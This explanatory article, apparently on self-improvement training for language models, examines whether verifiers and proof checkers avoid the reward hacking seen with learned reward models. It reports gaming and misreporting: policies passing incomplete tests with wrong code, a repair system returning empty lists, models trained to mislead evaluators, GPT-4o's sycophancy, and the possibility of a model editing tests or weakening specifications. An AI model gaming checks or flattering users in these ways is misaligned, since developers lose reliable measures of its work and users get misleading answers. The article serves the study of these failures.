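# Does checking against ground truth avoid reward hacking? Self-improvement with verifiers and with learned reward models

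## Two ways to score a model that learns from its own output

A large language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. Much of its later training uses text that it writes itself. The model answers a set of prompts, a scorer gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Repeating this thousands of times can improve a model a great deal without anyone writing worked solutions for it to copy. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reported that a model's average score on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 such steps.

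The *intended task* is whatever the designers want done, whether or not they have written it down exactly. Training raises a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for that task. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy while performance on the intended task falls or fails to improve. Suppose a scorer accepts 40 of a model's 100 responses early in training, of which 36 are correct, and 60 of 100 later on, of which 30 are correct. The score has risen by half, but the model has become worse at the task. The number of *accepted errors*, wrong responses that the scorer accepts, has grown from 4 to 30.

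Developers mostly produce the score in one of two ways. They fit a second neural network to people's judgements of which responses are better, or they write a program that accepts or rejects each response by a fixed rule. Networks fitted to human judgements are known to be vulnerable to reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that researchers have widely assumed rewards from fixed rules to be difficult to game.

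### Sample, score, update

The model under training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. A round of training begins by drawing several responses to the same prompt from that distribution. The scorer gives each one a reward, and the algorithm then has to turn rewards into changes of probability. One popular method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each response with the others in its group:

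$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards (how widely they spread), and $A_i$ is the response's *advantage*. Training makes the words of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a scorer accepts two of eight programs written for the same prompt, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each accepted program gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each rejected one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If one of the two accepted programs is wrong, it still gets +1.73, the same as the right one. If the scorer accepts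 only one of the eight, that program's advantage rises to about +2.65, so when the model cannot yet solve a prompt, a single wrongly accepted program is reinforced especially strongly. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that round.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. With an accept-or-reject scorer, training maximises the probability of acceptance, averaged over prompts. Shifting probability from correct responses to accepted errors leaves that average unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that preferentially keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate probability on the scorer's mistakes, even if the model has nothing like a plan to exploit its scorer.

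Most versions of the loop also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure of that movement is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy $\pi$, of the log of how much more likely each response has become than under the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

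If only two responses are possible and training moves their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence goes from 0 to about 0.37. Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta$ is a constant the developers choose. The penalty limits how much the policy can change, but it doesn't depend on whether a response is correct, so it limits good changes as well as bad ones.

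### A score from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its rewards from a *learned reward model*. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked model outputs, between four and nine for each prompt. The researchers broke the rankings into pairs and trained a network $r_\theta$ to give the preferred response $y_w$ of each pair a higher number than the other response $y_l$, by minimising

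$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. As it happens, the contractors whose rankings went into the training agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the network was learning a target on which people themselves disagreed in more than a quarter of cases.

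A reward model can score anything people have opinions about. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained reward models to rate code for readability and security as well as correctness, and these models can score code that is hard to run. The weakness of a reward model is that it learned from a limited set of comparisons, while the policy keeps producing new kinds of text. DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale runs. It had no fixed rule for scoring general helpfulness and safety, so it used reward models for those, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

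### A score from a fixed rule

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a *checker*. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), where the checker gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered school and competition mathematics and precise instructions that a short program can test, such as "use exactly three paragraphs". The final version of the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained with a $\beta$ of 0.05. At those settings, the divergence would have to reach 200 before the penalty cancelled the reward for one accepted response, so the penalty constrains the model only weakly if the checker has a flaw.

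Checkers differ in how much their acceptance establishes. With the strongest kind, someone writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must guarantee, and a proof assistant such as Lean or a program verifier such as Dafny accepts the program only with a formal proof that it meets the specification on every possible input. Test suites run the program on a finite list of inputs, so a policy can pass the tests and remain wrong on every input they omit, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. Tests are still the dominant source of reward in training for code, according to Paul and colleagues. One reason is that tests, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) observes, work in any mainstream programming language without a special verifier.

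An answer key establishes the least about a response, because the checker only extracts the last number or the boxed expression and compares it with a stored answer. It can therefore accept a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. It can also reject a correct response, which is called a *false negative*. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" because the key lists "1/2". False negatives waste correct responses, but they don't train the model on errors, as accepting a flawed response does.

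### One sorting function under each scorer

Suppose the intended task is a function that sorts a list of whole numbers into increasing order. Here is a wrong one, in the programming language Python:

```
def sort(xs):
    if not xs: return []
    p = xs[0]
    return (sort([x for x in xs if x < p]) + [p]
            + sort([x for x in xs if x > p]))
```

It picks the first number, sorts the smaller numbers to its left and the larger ones to its right, and drops any other copies of the first number. Given [2, 2, 1], it returns [1, 2].

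A preference model receives the program's text and any explanation that comes with it. This program is short and looks like a textbook method, so a hurried reader would probably rate it highly, and a model trained on such readers' ratings probably would too. Showing the scorer the code's output helps some models but not others. *BigCodeArena* (2025) asked language models to predict which of two coding responses people had preferred, or whether they had called it a tie. When the models were given the code's output, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.3%, while InternVL3-78B's fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

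Five unit tests now do the scoring. Their inputs are [], [7], [2, 1], [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4, 3, 2, 1], each paired with its correct output. The faulty function passes all five because none of these lists contains a repeated number. A cruder program that stores the five expected outputs and returns every other list unchanged also passes.

To be scored against an answer key, the prompt has to become a question with one answer, such as what [3, 1, 2] looks like after sorting. A response can use the invalid rule "to sort a list, move its first item to the end" and still get full reward, because the rule happens to produce [1, 2, 3]. Gupta and Joshi count this as an accepted error if the designers wanted the reward to reflect valid reasoning, and as a correct answer otherwise.

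A formal postcondition is a condition that the output must meet whenever the program finishes, for example "the output is ordered". A verifier can prove that this holds for every possible input list, which no number of tests could do, and the program with five stored outputs fails. But Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use this specification to show that a program can be proved to meet its specification without doing what was intended. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies the postcondition, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The function that loses repeated numbers also satisfies it.

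| Program | Preference model | Five tests | "The output is ordered" | Sorts every list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | probably high | pass | accepted | yes |
| Sort that loses repeats | probably high | pass | accepted | no |
| Five stored outputs | probably low | pass | rejected | no |
| Always the empty list | probably low | fails four | accepted | no |

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes a test at MIT Lincoln Labs of GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by random variation and selection. Researchers ran it on a sorting program with a bug and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list every time, which counts as being in order. Although these were tests rather than proofs, checking more inputs would not have helped, because the condition itself was at fault.

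The missing condition is that the output must be a permutation of the input, with the same items, each appearing as many times as before. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a correct sorting function as one whose output is always both ordered and a permutation of the input. It also notes that for lists without repeats, being a permutation is equivalent to having the same members. A check that used this shortcut on lists with repeats would still accept the faulty function.

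### Two meanings of "ground truth"

The empty-list program's output is always ordered, but the program doesn't sort. "Ground truth" can mean either meeting a written specification or succeeding at the intended task. Whether checking against ground truth avoids reward hacking depends on which meaning we use.

If "ground truth" means the specification, checking against it avoids reward hacking almost by definition. A *sound* checker accepts only what satisfies the specification, so a policy cannot raise its score with programs that violate it. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) use the term in this sense in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. Gupta and Joshi summarise the survey's position as saying that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking, since a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. But Srivastava and Aggarwal also concede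 that a reward for final answers treats a lucky guess the same as a rigorous proof.

If ground truth means success at the intended task, whether checking against it avoids reward hacking depends on the *specification gap*, the difference between what the checker tests and what the designers wanted. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that human feedback and verifiable rewards share a flaw, because each compresses a rich aim into a poorer signal. This seems a fair warning but too strong as a general rule. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a single score can fully represent the ordering a particular task needs. For example, a checker that requires a sorting function's output to be an ordered permutation of its input leaves no gap if the designers care only about what the function returns. If they also care about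 speed, there is a gap, because a very slow sort still passes.

The choice of scorer matters in practice even when the checker is imperfect. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on an imperfect reward model of human judgement taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When they instead rewarded correct answers and passing programs, correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators approved far fewer wrong responses. However, they judged whether programs were correct using a test suite, so the comparison could not reveal errors that the tests missed.

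With a checker as the scorer, acceptance and the intended task can come apart in four places:

- The specification may not say what the designers meant, as when "ordered" leaves out "the same items".
- The checker may accept a proof or program that does not satisfy the specification, through a bug or an assumption it should have refused.
- The tests or answer key may cover only part of the task, as five lists without repeats do.
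- The model may be able to reach the scorer, and edit the tests or weaken the specification instead of solving the problem.

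## What happens when a learned reward model is optimised

Training moves a policy towards responses unlike any that people compared to produce the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on such responses. Developers hope to avoid this failure by checking responses against ground truth instead. How much that could help depends on how large the failure gets with a reward model and how far the usual remedies reduce it.

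### How comparisons become scores

The loss for InstructGPT's reward model comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula in which the probability of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$, where $r$ is the score, $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the network to maximise the likelihood of the dataset, which is the product of these probabilities over every choice people made. If people preferred response A to response B in three comparisons out of four, the likelihood is $p^3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the modelled probability of preferring A. This is greatest at $p = 0.75$, so the best fit puts A's score $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ above B's.

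Only score differences between responses to the same prompt affect the likelihood. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding 100 to every score for one prompt changes nothing. The score of a response that nobody compared doesn't affect the likelihood either, and the network produces that score by extrapolating from the responses it was trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the longer answer was better in every training comparison, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra words help.

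The comparisons also tend to use outputs the policy produced before training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that these outputs mostly earn low scores, so the reward model can diverge from human preferences on high-scoring outputs, which the policy learns to produce during training.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models trained on the same data differ. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed, with five fine-tuning runs from each. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different ones highest more than half the time. In a test on summarisation, the reward models' rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

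Training can turn a small scoring error into a large change of probability. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ (the constant $\beta$ in the training objective above), the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

If two responses are equally good and start out equally likely, but the reward model scores one of them 1 point too high, optimisation with $\lambda = 1$ makes the overrated response 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting loss, compared with training on a perfect reward, grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\lambda$.

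### The rise and fall of the true reward

Having people judge responses throughout many training runs would have been very expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This *gold* model defined what counted as a good response. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

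They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The reinforcement learning runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends, mostly without a KL penalty. With both methods the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold reward well:

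$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain over the starting policy, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises early on, and $\beta$ describes how fast the gain erodes. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

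With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ gain is $d(1 - 0.2d)$. The gain peaks at $d = 2.5$, where its slope, $1 - 0.4d$, is zero and the KL divergence is $2.5^2 = 6.25$. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak is at about 1,400 responses per prompt.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Responses drawn per prompt | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
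| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

With these coefficients, sampling 22,000 responses instead of 147 takes 150 times as much computation and yields the same gold reward. Best-of-$n$ would need 200 billion responses to lose the whole gain, so it wastes computation long before it does serious harm.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps in these runs, so training for longer takes the policy past its peak. With the same two coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^4 \approx 55$, a KL divergence of about 3,000. The real coefficients differ between the two methods, so the heights of the curves are not comparable. But reinforcement learning did need far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to improve the policy and to make it worse,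 so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

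The KL penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, but did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings.

Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy then score, on average, 1 point above average on the gold reward. Selecting harder would always raise the expected gold reward, though only by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data, where the link between proxy and gold reward weakens. Their experiment does not cover the further problem that real labels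 can differ from what the designers want, because it treats the gold model's labels as right by definition.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and it gives the policy no information about any others. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, so extra data help more and more slowly. The KL divergence $K$ that the developers allow sets a separate limit, and the gain cannot exceed the lower of the two:

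$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula implies that the divergence budget should grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one adds nothing except the risk of exploiting the proxy's errors. Growth this slow is discouraging for anyone who hopes to buy safety with more labels. If the achievable gain goes as $\sqrt{\log M}$, raising the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 increases it by only about a quarter.

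To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached. With the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, too close to tell it apart from $\sqrt{\log M}$ for that proxy. The same pattern appeared when random noise changed a third of the labels. These results are good evidence that the peak grows very slowly with $M$, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. All the labels came from a reward model, and the researchers selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy rather than training a policy.

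Monteiro Paes and colleagues revised another part of the 2022 account, that the reward being optimised grows with the square root of the KL divergence. They proved that the best achievable gain equals $\lambda$ times the sum of the KL divergences from the old policy to the new and from the new to the old. The square-root rule holds exactly only in special cases, such as when rewards follow a bell curve. In their experiments, best-of-$n$ came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short.

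### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, so the policy also serves as the reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the results. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. When this movement was only loosely constrained, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. One of the related methods, IPO, showed little or no decline with the largest model. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these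 results, although a simple quadratic in $d$ did about equally well.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the problem arises because comparisons don't fully determine the policy. In their example, there are three possible responses, and the data consist of one person who preferred A to B and one who preferred B to A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a policy can minimise it by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each of them 1% and response C the other 98%, even though nobody judged C. Real preference data cover only a minute fraction of possible responses, so a very wide range of policies can fit them equally well.

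*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for judge models, which are language models that score responses against a written list of criteria. In one medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score rose to 72%.

### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

In these experiments, the gold reward fell after the policy had moved a long way. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the proxy can diverge from true quality even when the policy barely moves, if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, so enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare.

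A reward model might overrate a response by more than $t$ points with probability $1/t^3$. A policy could then behave as before 99% of the time and give responses overrated by more than 1,000 points the other 1% of the time. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least 10, for a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead gave responses overrated by more than a million points, once in every 100,000 answers, the reward would rise by at least 10 again, with a divergence of about 0.0003. True quality would hardly change, because almost every answer would be the same as before. With a light tail, such as a probability of $e^{-t}$, either version would require a divergence of about 10.

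Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might never find such a policy, even where one exists. They also point out that the effect cannot occur when the reward is bounded. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 therefore avoids this failure, but it can still accept wrong responses.

They also prove that loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Independence is a strong condition, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, only mediocre responses have noisy scores, so nearly all the extreme scores go to them, and selecting for those scores doesn't improve true quality.

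Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but the strings they found were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the reward by 0.03. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the falling curves of 2022. The researchers suspect that the errors were not independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make responses worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats the method as a problem in statistics, lists the conditions under which optimising a proxy stays safe among the field's most important open problems.

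### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term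 feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour gave generally good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results.

This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. The company made several changes at once, so the assessment can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. Still, the mistake resembles the problem Gao and colleagues left out of their experiment more than the one they measured. If users did reward flattery, a perfectly accurate model of their feedback would have rewarded it too, and more feedback of the same kind would not have helped.

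### Stopping early, relabelling and ensembles

The easiest remedy is to stop before the peak, as DeepSeek-AI did by using its preference-based rewards only for the last 400 steps. But the peak is hard to locate because the proxy reward keeps rising past it. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's training loss and its accuracy at predicting preferences were both poor guides to the quality of the resulting policy. Developers therefore need an independent measure of quality, but such measures can also miss the problem, as OpenAI found. Wang and colleagues note that stopping early also does not make the reward more reliable.

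Collecting new labels addresses the reward model's errors directly. After each round of training, people compare the new policy's outputs, and developers fit a new reward model that covers the region the policy has reached. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If each of $k$ rounds covers an equal part of the distance $d$ and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d \log k$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $d = 10$, the gain is 5.4 after one round and 8.2 after four.

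Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold reward model in place of people. After one round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round started again from the original policy. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Continuing from the previous round's policy was risky, because a policy that had exploited one reward model often failed to recover under a better one. *RLHF Deciphered* notes that relabelling with real people is also slow and expensive.

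Developers can use ensembles to try to get more from the labels they already have. They train several reward models on the same data and lower the score of responses on which the models disagree. Imagine that five models score a bad response 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all give a decent response 1.8. Averaging the scores favours the bad response, 2.0 to 1.8. Taking the lowest score favours the decent one, 1.8 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favours the decent one, 1.8 to 0.

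Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with five reward models and a gold model. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented any visible fall in the gold reward, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging the scores did not prevent a fall when the labels included these errors. Under PPO, taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent the fall, and its final performance was noticeably worse. The extra compute needed to run several models need not be a serious obstacle, since *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a similar gold reward from one network with three output layers.

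Eisenstein and colleagues worked with comparisons made by people, and their results are less encouraging. Each reward model's scores for a prompt can be off by an arbitrary constant, so the researchers first had to give the five models a common zero point before taking the lowest score. Ensembles then beat single models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But no ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. Summaries became too short when the researchers optimised for factual consistency and too long when they optimised for quality, and a chat assistant started giving formulaic answers.

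Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the theory behind this. If the models' errors average out to zero, training on a large enough ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward, but an error that all the models share remains however many are added. For example, five reward models fitted to the same thumbs-up data would probably all reward flattery.

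## How proof checkers and program verifiers drive self-improvement

A proof checker applies fixed rules of logic and has no training data, so unlike a learned reward model, it is as reliable on a new kind of proof as on one from a textbook. But it gives no credit for a proof that is almost right, so a policy that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Much of the research on training with proof checkers and program verifiers tries to overcome this problem.

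### One round of training with Lean

A round starts from a formal statement. This one, in Lean, says that if $p$ and $q$ are both true, then $q$ and $p$ are both true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The policy receives the first line and writes the other three. Each of those three lines contains a *tactic*, a command that closes the current goal or breaks it into simpler ones. Lean takes the statement as its first goal and runs the tactics in order, as Kim and Yun (2026) describe in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. Here `constructor` splits "$q$ and $p$" into two goals, $q$ and $p$. The assumption `h` contains a proof of each, so `h.2` closes the first goal and `h.1` closes the second.

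Lean *elaborates* the tactics into a *proof term* as it runs them. A proof term is a single expression that contains the whole proof. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming languages, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The proof term here is `And.intro h.2 h.1`, which pairs a proof of $q$ with a proof of $p$. Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks proofs, then confirms that the term has the statement as its type. If the policy had written `h.1` for the first goal, elaboration would have stopped with an error, because `h.1` proves $p$ and the goal was $q$.

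An accepted proof gets a reward of 1 and a rejected proof gets 0, and GRPO or a similar algorithm uses these rewards to update the model. A simpler method, *expert iteration*, fine-tunes the model on only the accepted proofs.

If the kernel is sound, acceptance guarantees that the statement follows from Lean's axioms, whatever $p$ and $q$ stand for. Persuasive wording doesn't help a proof pass, because Lean discards comments before elaboration, so a remark such as "this is clearly true by symmetry" never reaches the kernel. The persuasive wrong answers that Wen and colleagues observed would score 0 in a Lean loop, just as unconvincing ones would.

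A rejected proof may still be valid, because training systems also reject proofs that take too long to check. Kim and Yun tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because it cut off even fairly simple proofs, and the 15-second limit gave the best results overall. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30, possibly because they steered the policy towards short, standard proofs. Training with a time limit therefore rewards only proofs that are both valid and quick to check.

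### AlphaProof: translated problems and training during the contest

Lean can score a proof of any formal statement, but people have written far fewer formal statements than ordinary mathematics problems. AlphaProof got its statements by *autoformalisation*, the automatic translation of informal problems into formal ones. Google DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into Lean (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). The training library grew to 80 million formal problems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Google DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

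A second network then tried to prove or disprove each statement. It used AlphaZero, the algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go, to search over proof steps, called tactics. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes each tactic as a move, with a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. Training on each verified proof strengthened the network, which could then attempt harder statements.

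Trying to disprove statements as well as prove them makes mistranslation less harmful. If the translator turns a true claim into a false one, a disproof of the false claim is still valid mathematics, and the policy can learn from it. The mistranslation does harm only if someone treats the result as an answer to the original problem. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the answers had to match the original problems, people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

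AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variations of each problem and trained on its own verified proofs of them to work toward a full solution to the original. Lean checked the proofs, so nobody had to write solutions to the variations. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, solved a fourth, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

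### Self-play, with one role proposing and the other proving

Expert iteration on a fixed set of statements soon stops helping, because correct proofs of the remaining statements are too rare to learn from. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) kept it going by having a language model write new statements as well as prove them. The model learns as a *prover* from its accepted proofs, and as a *conjecturer* from those of its own statements that the prover could only just prove, so the statements get harder as the prover improves.

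After generating 51.3 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in training, the system had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formalised problems. The best previous result with expert iteration was 13.1%. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American university competition, it proved 8 of 644 problems (1.2%) with 3,200 attempts at each. By March 2026, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) had reached 41.5% on PutnamBench with at most 220 attempts per problem.

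Lean guarantees that the proofs in such a loop are valid, but not that the statements are worth proving. Being only just provable is an imperfect proxy for being useful to practise on. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the conjectures in Dong and Ma's system tended to cluster around a few topics even when the starting statements were diverse, and that the shifting mix of training data made learning unstable. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) therefore treats it as an open mathematical question when self-play can enlarge the set of theorems a system can prove. A narrow range of conjectures wastes computation but doesn't teach the prover false mathematics.

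### When almost every proof fails

GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. If a policy can prove a statement 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained only on statements that the starting model proved in one to four of eight attempts. This left 3,800 statements for one model and 1,700 for another. The filter also removed the statements hardest for the model, which developers would most like it to learn to prove.

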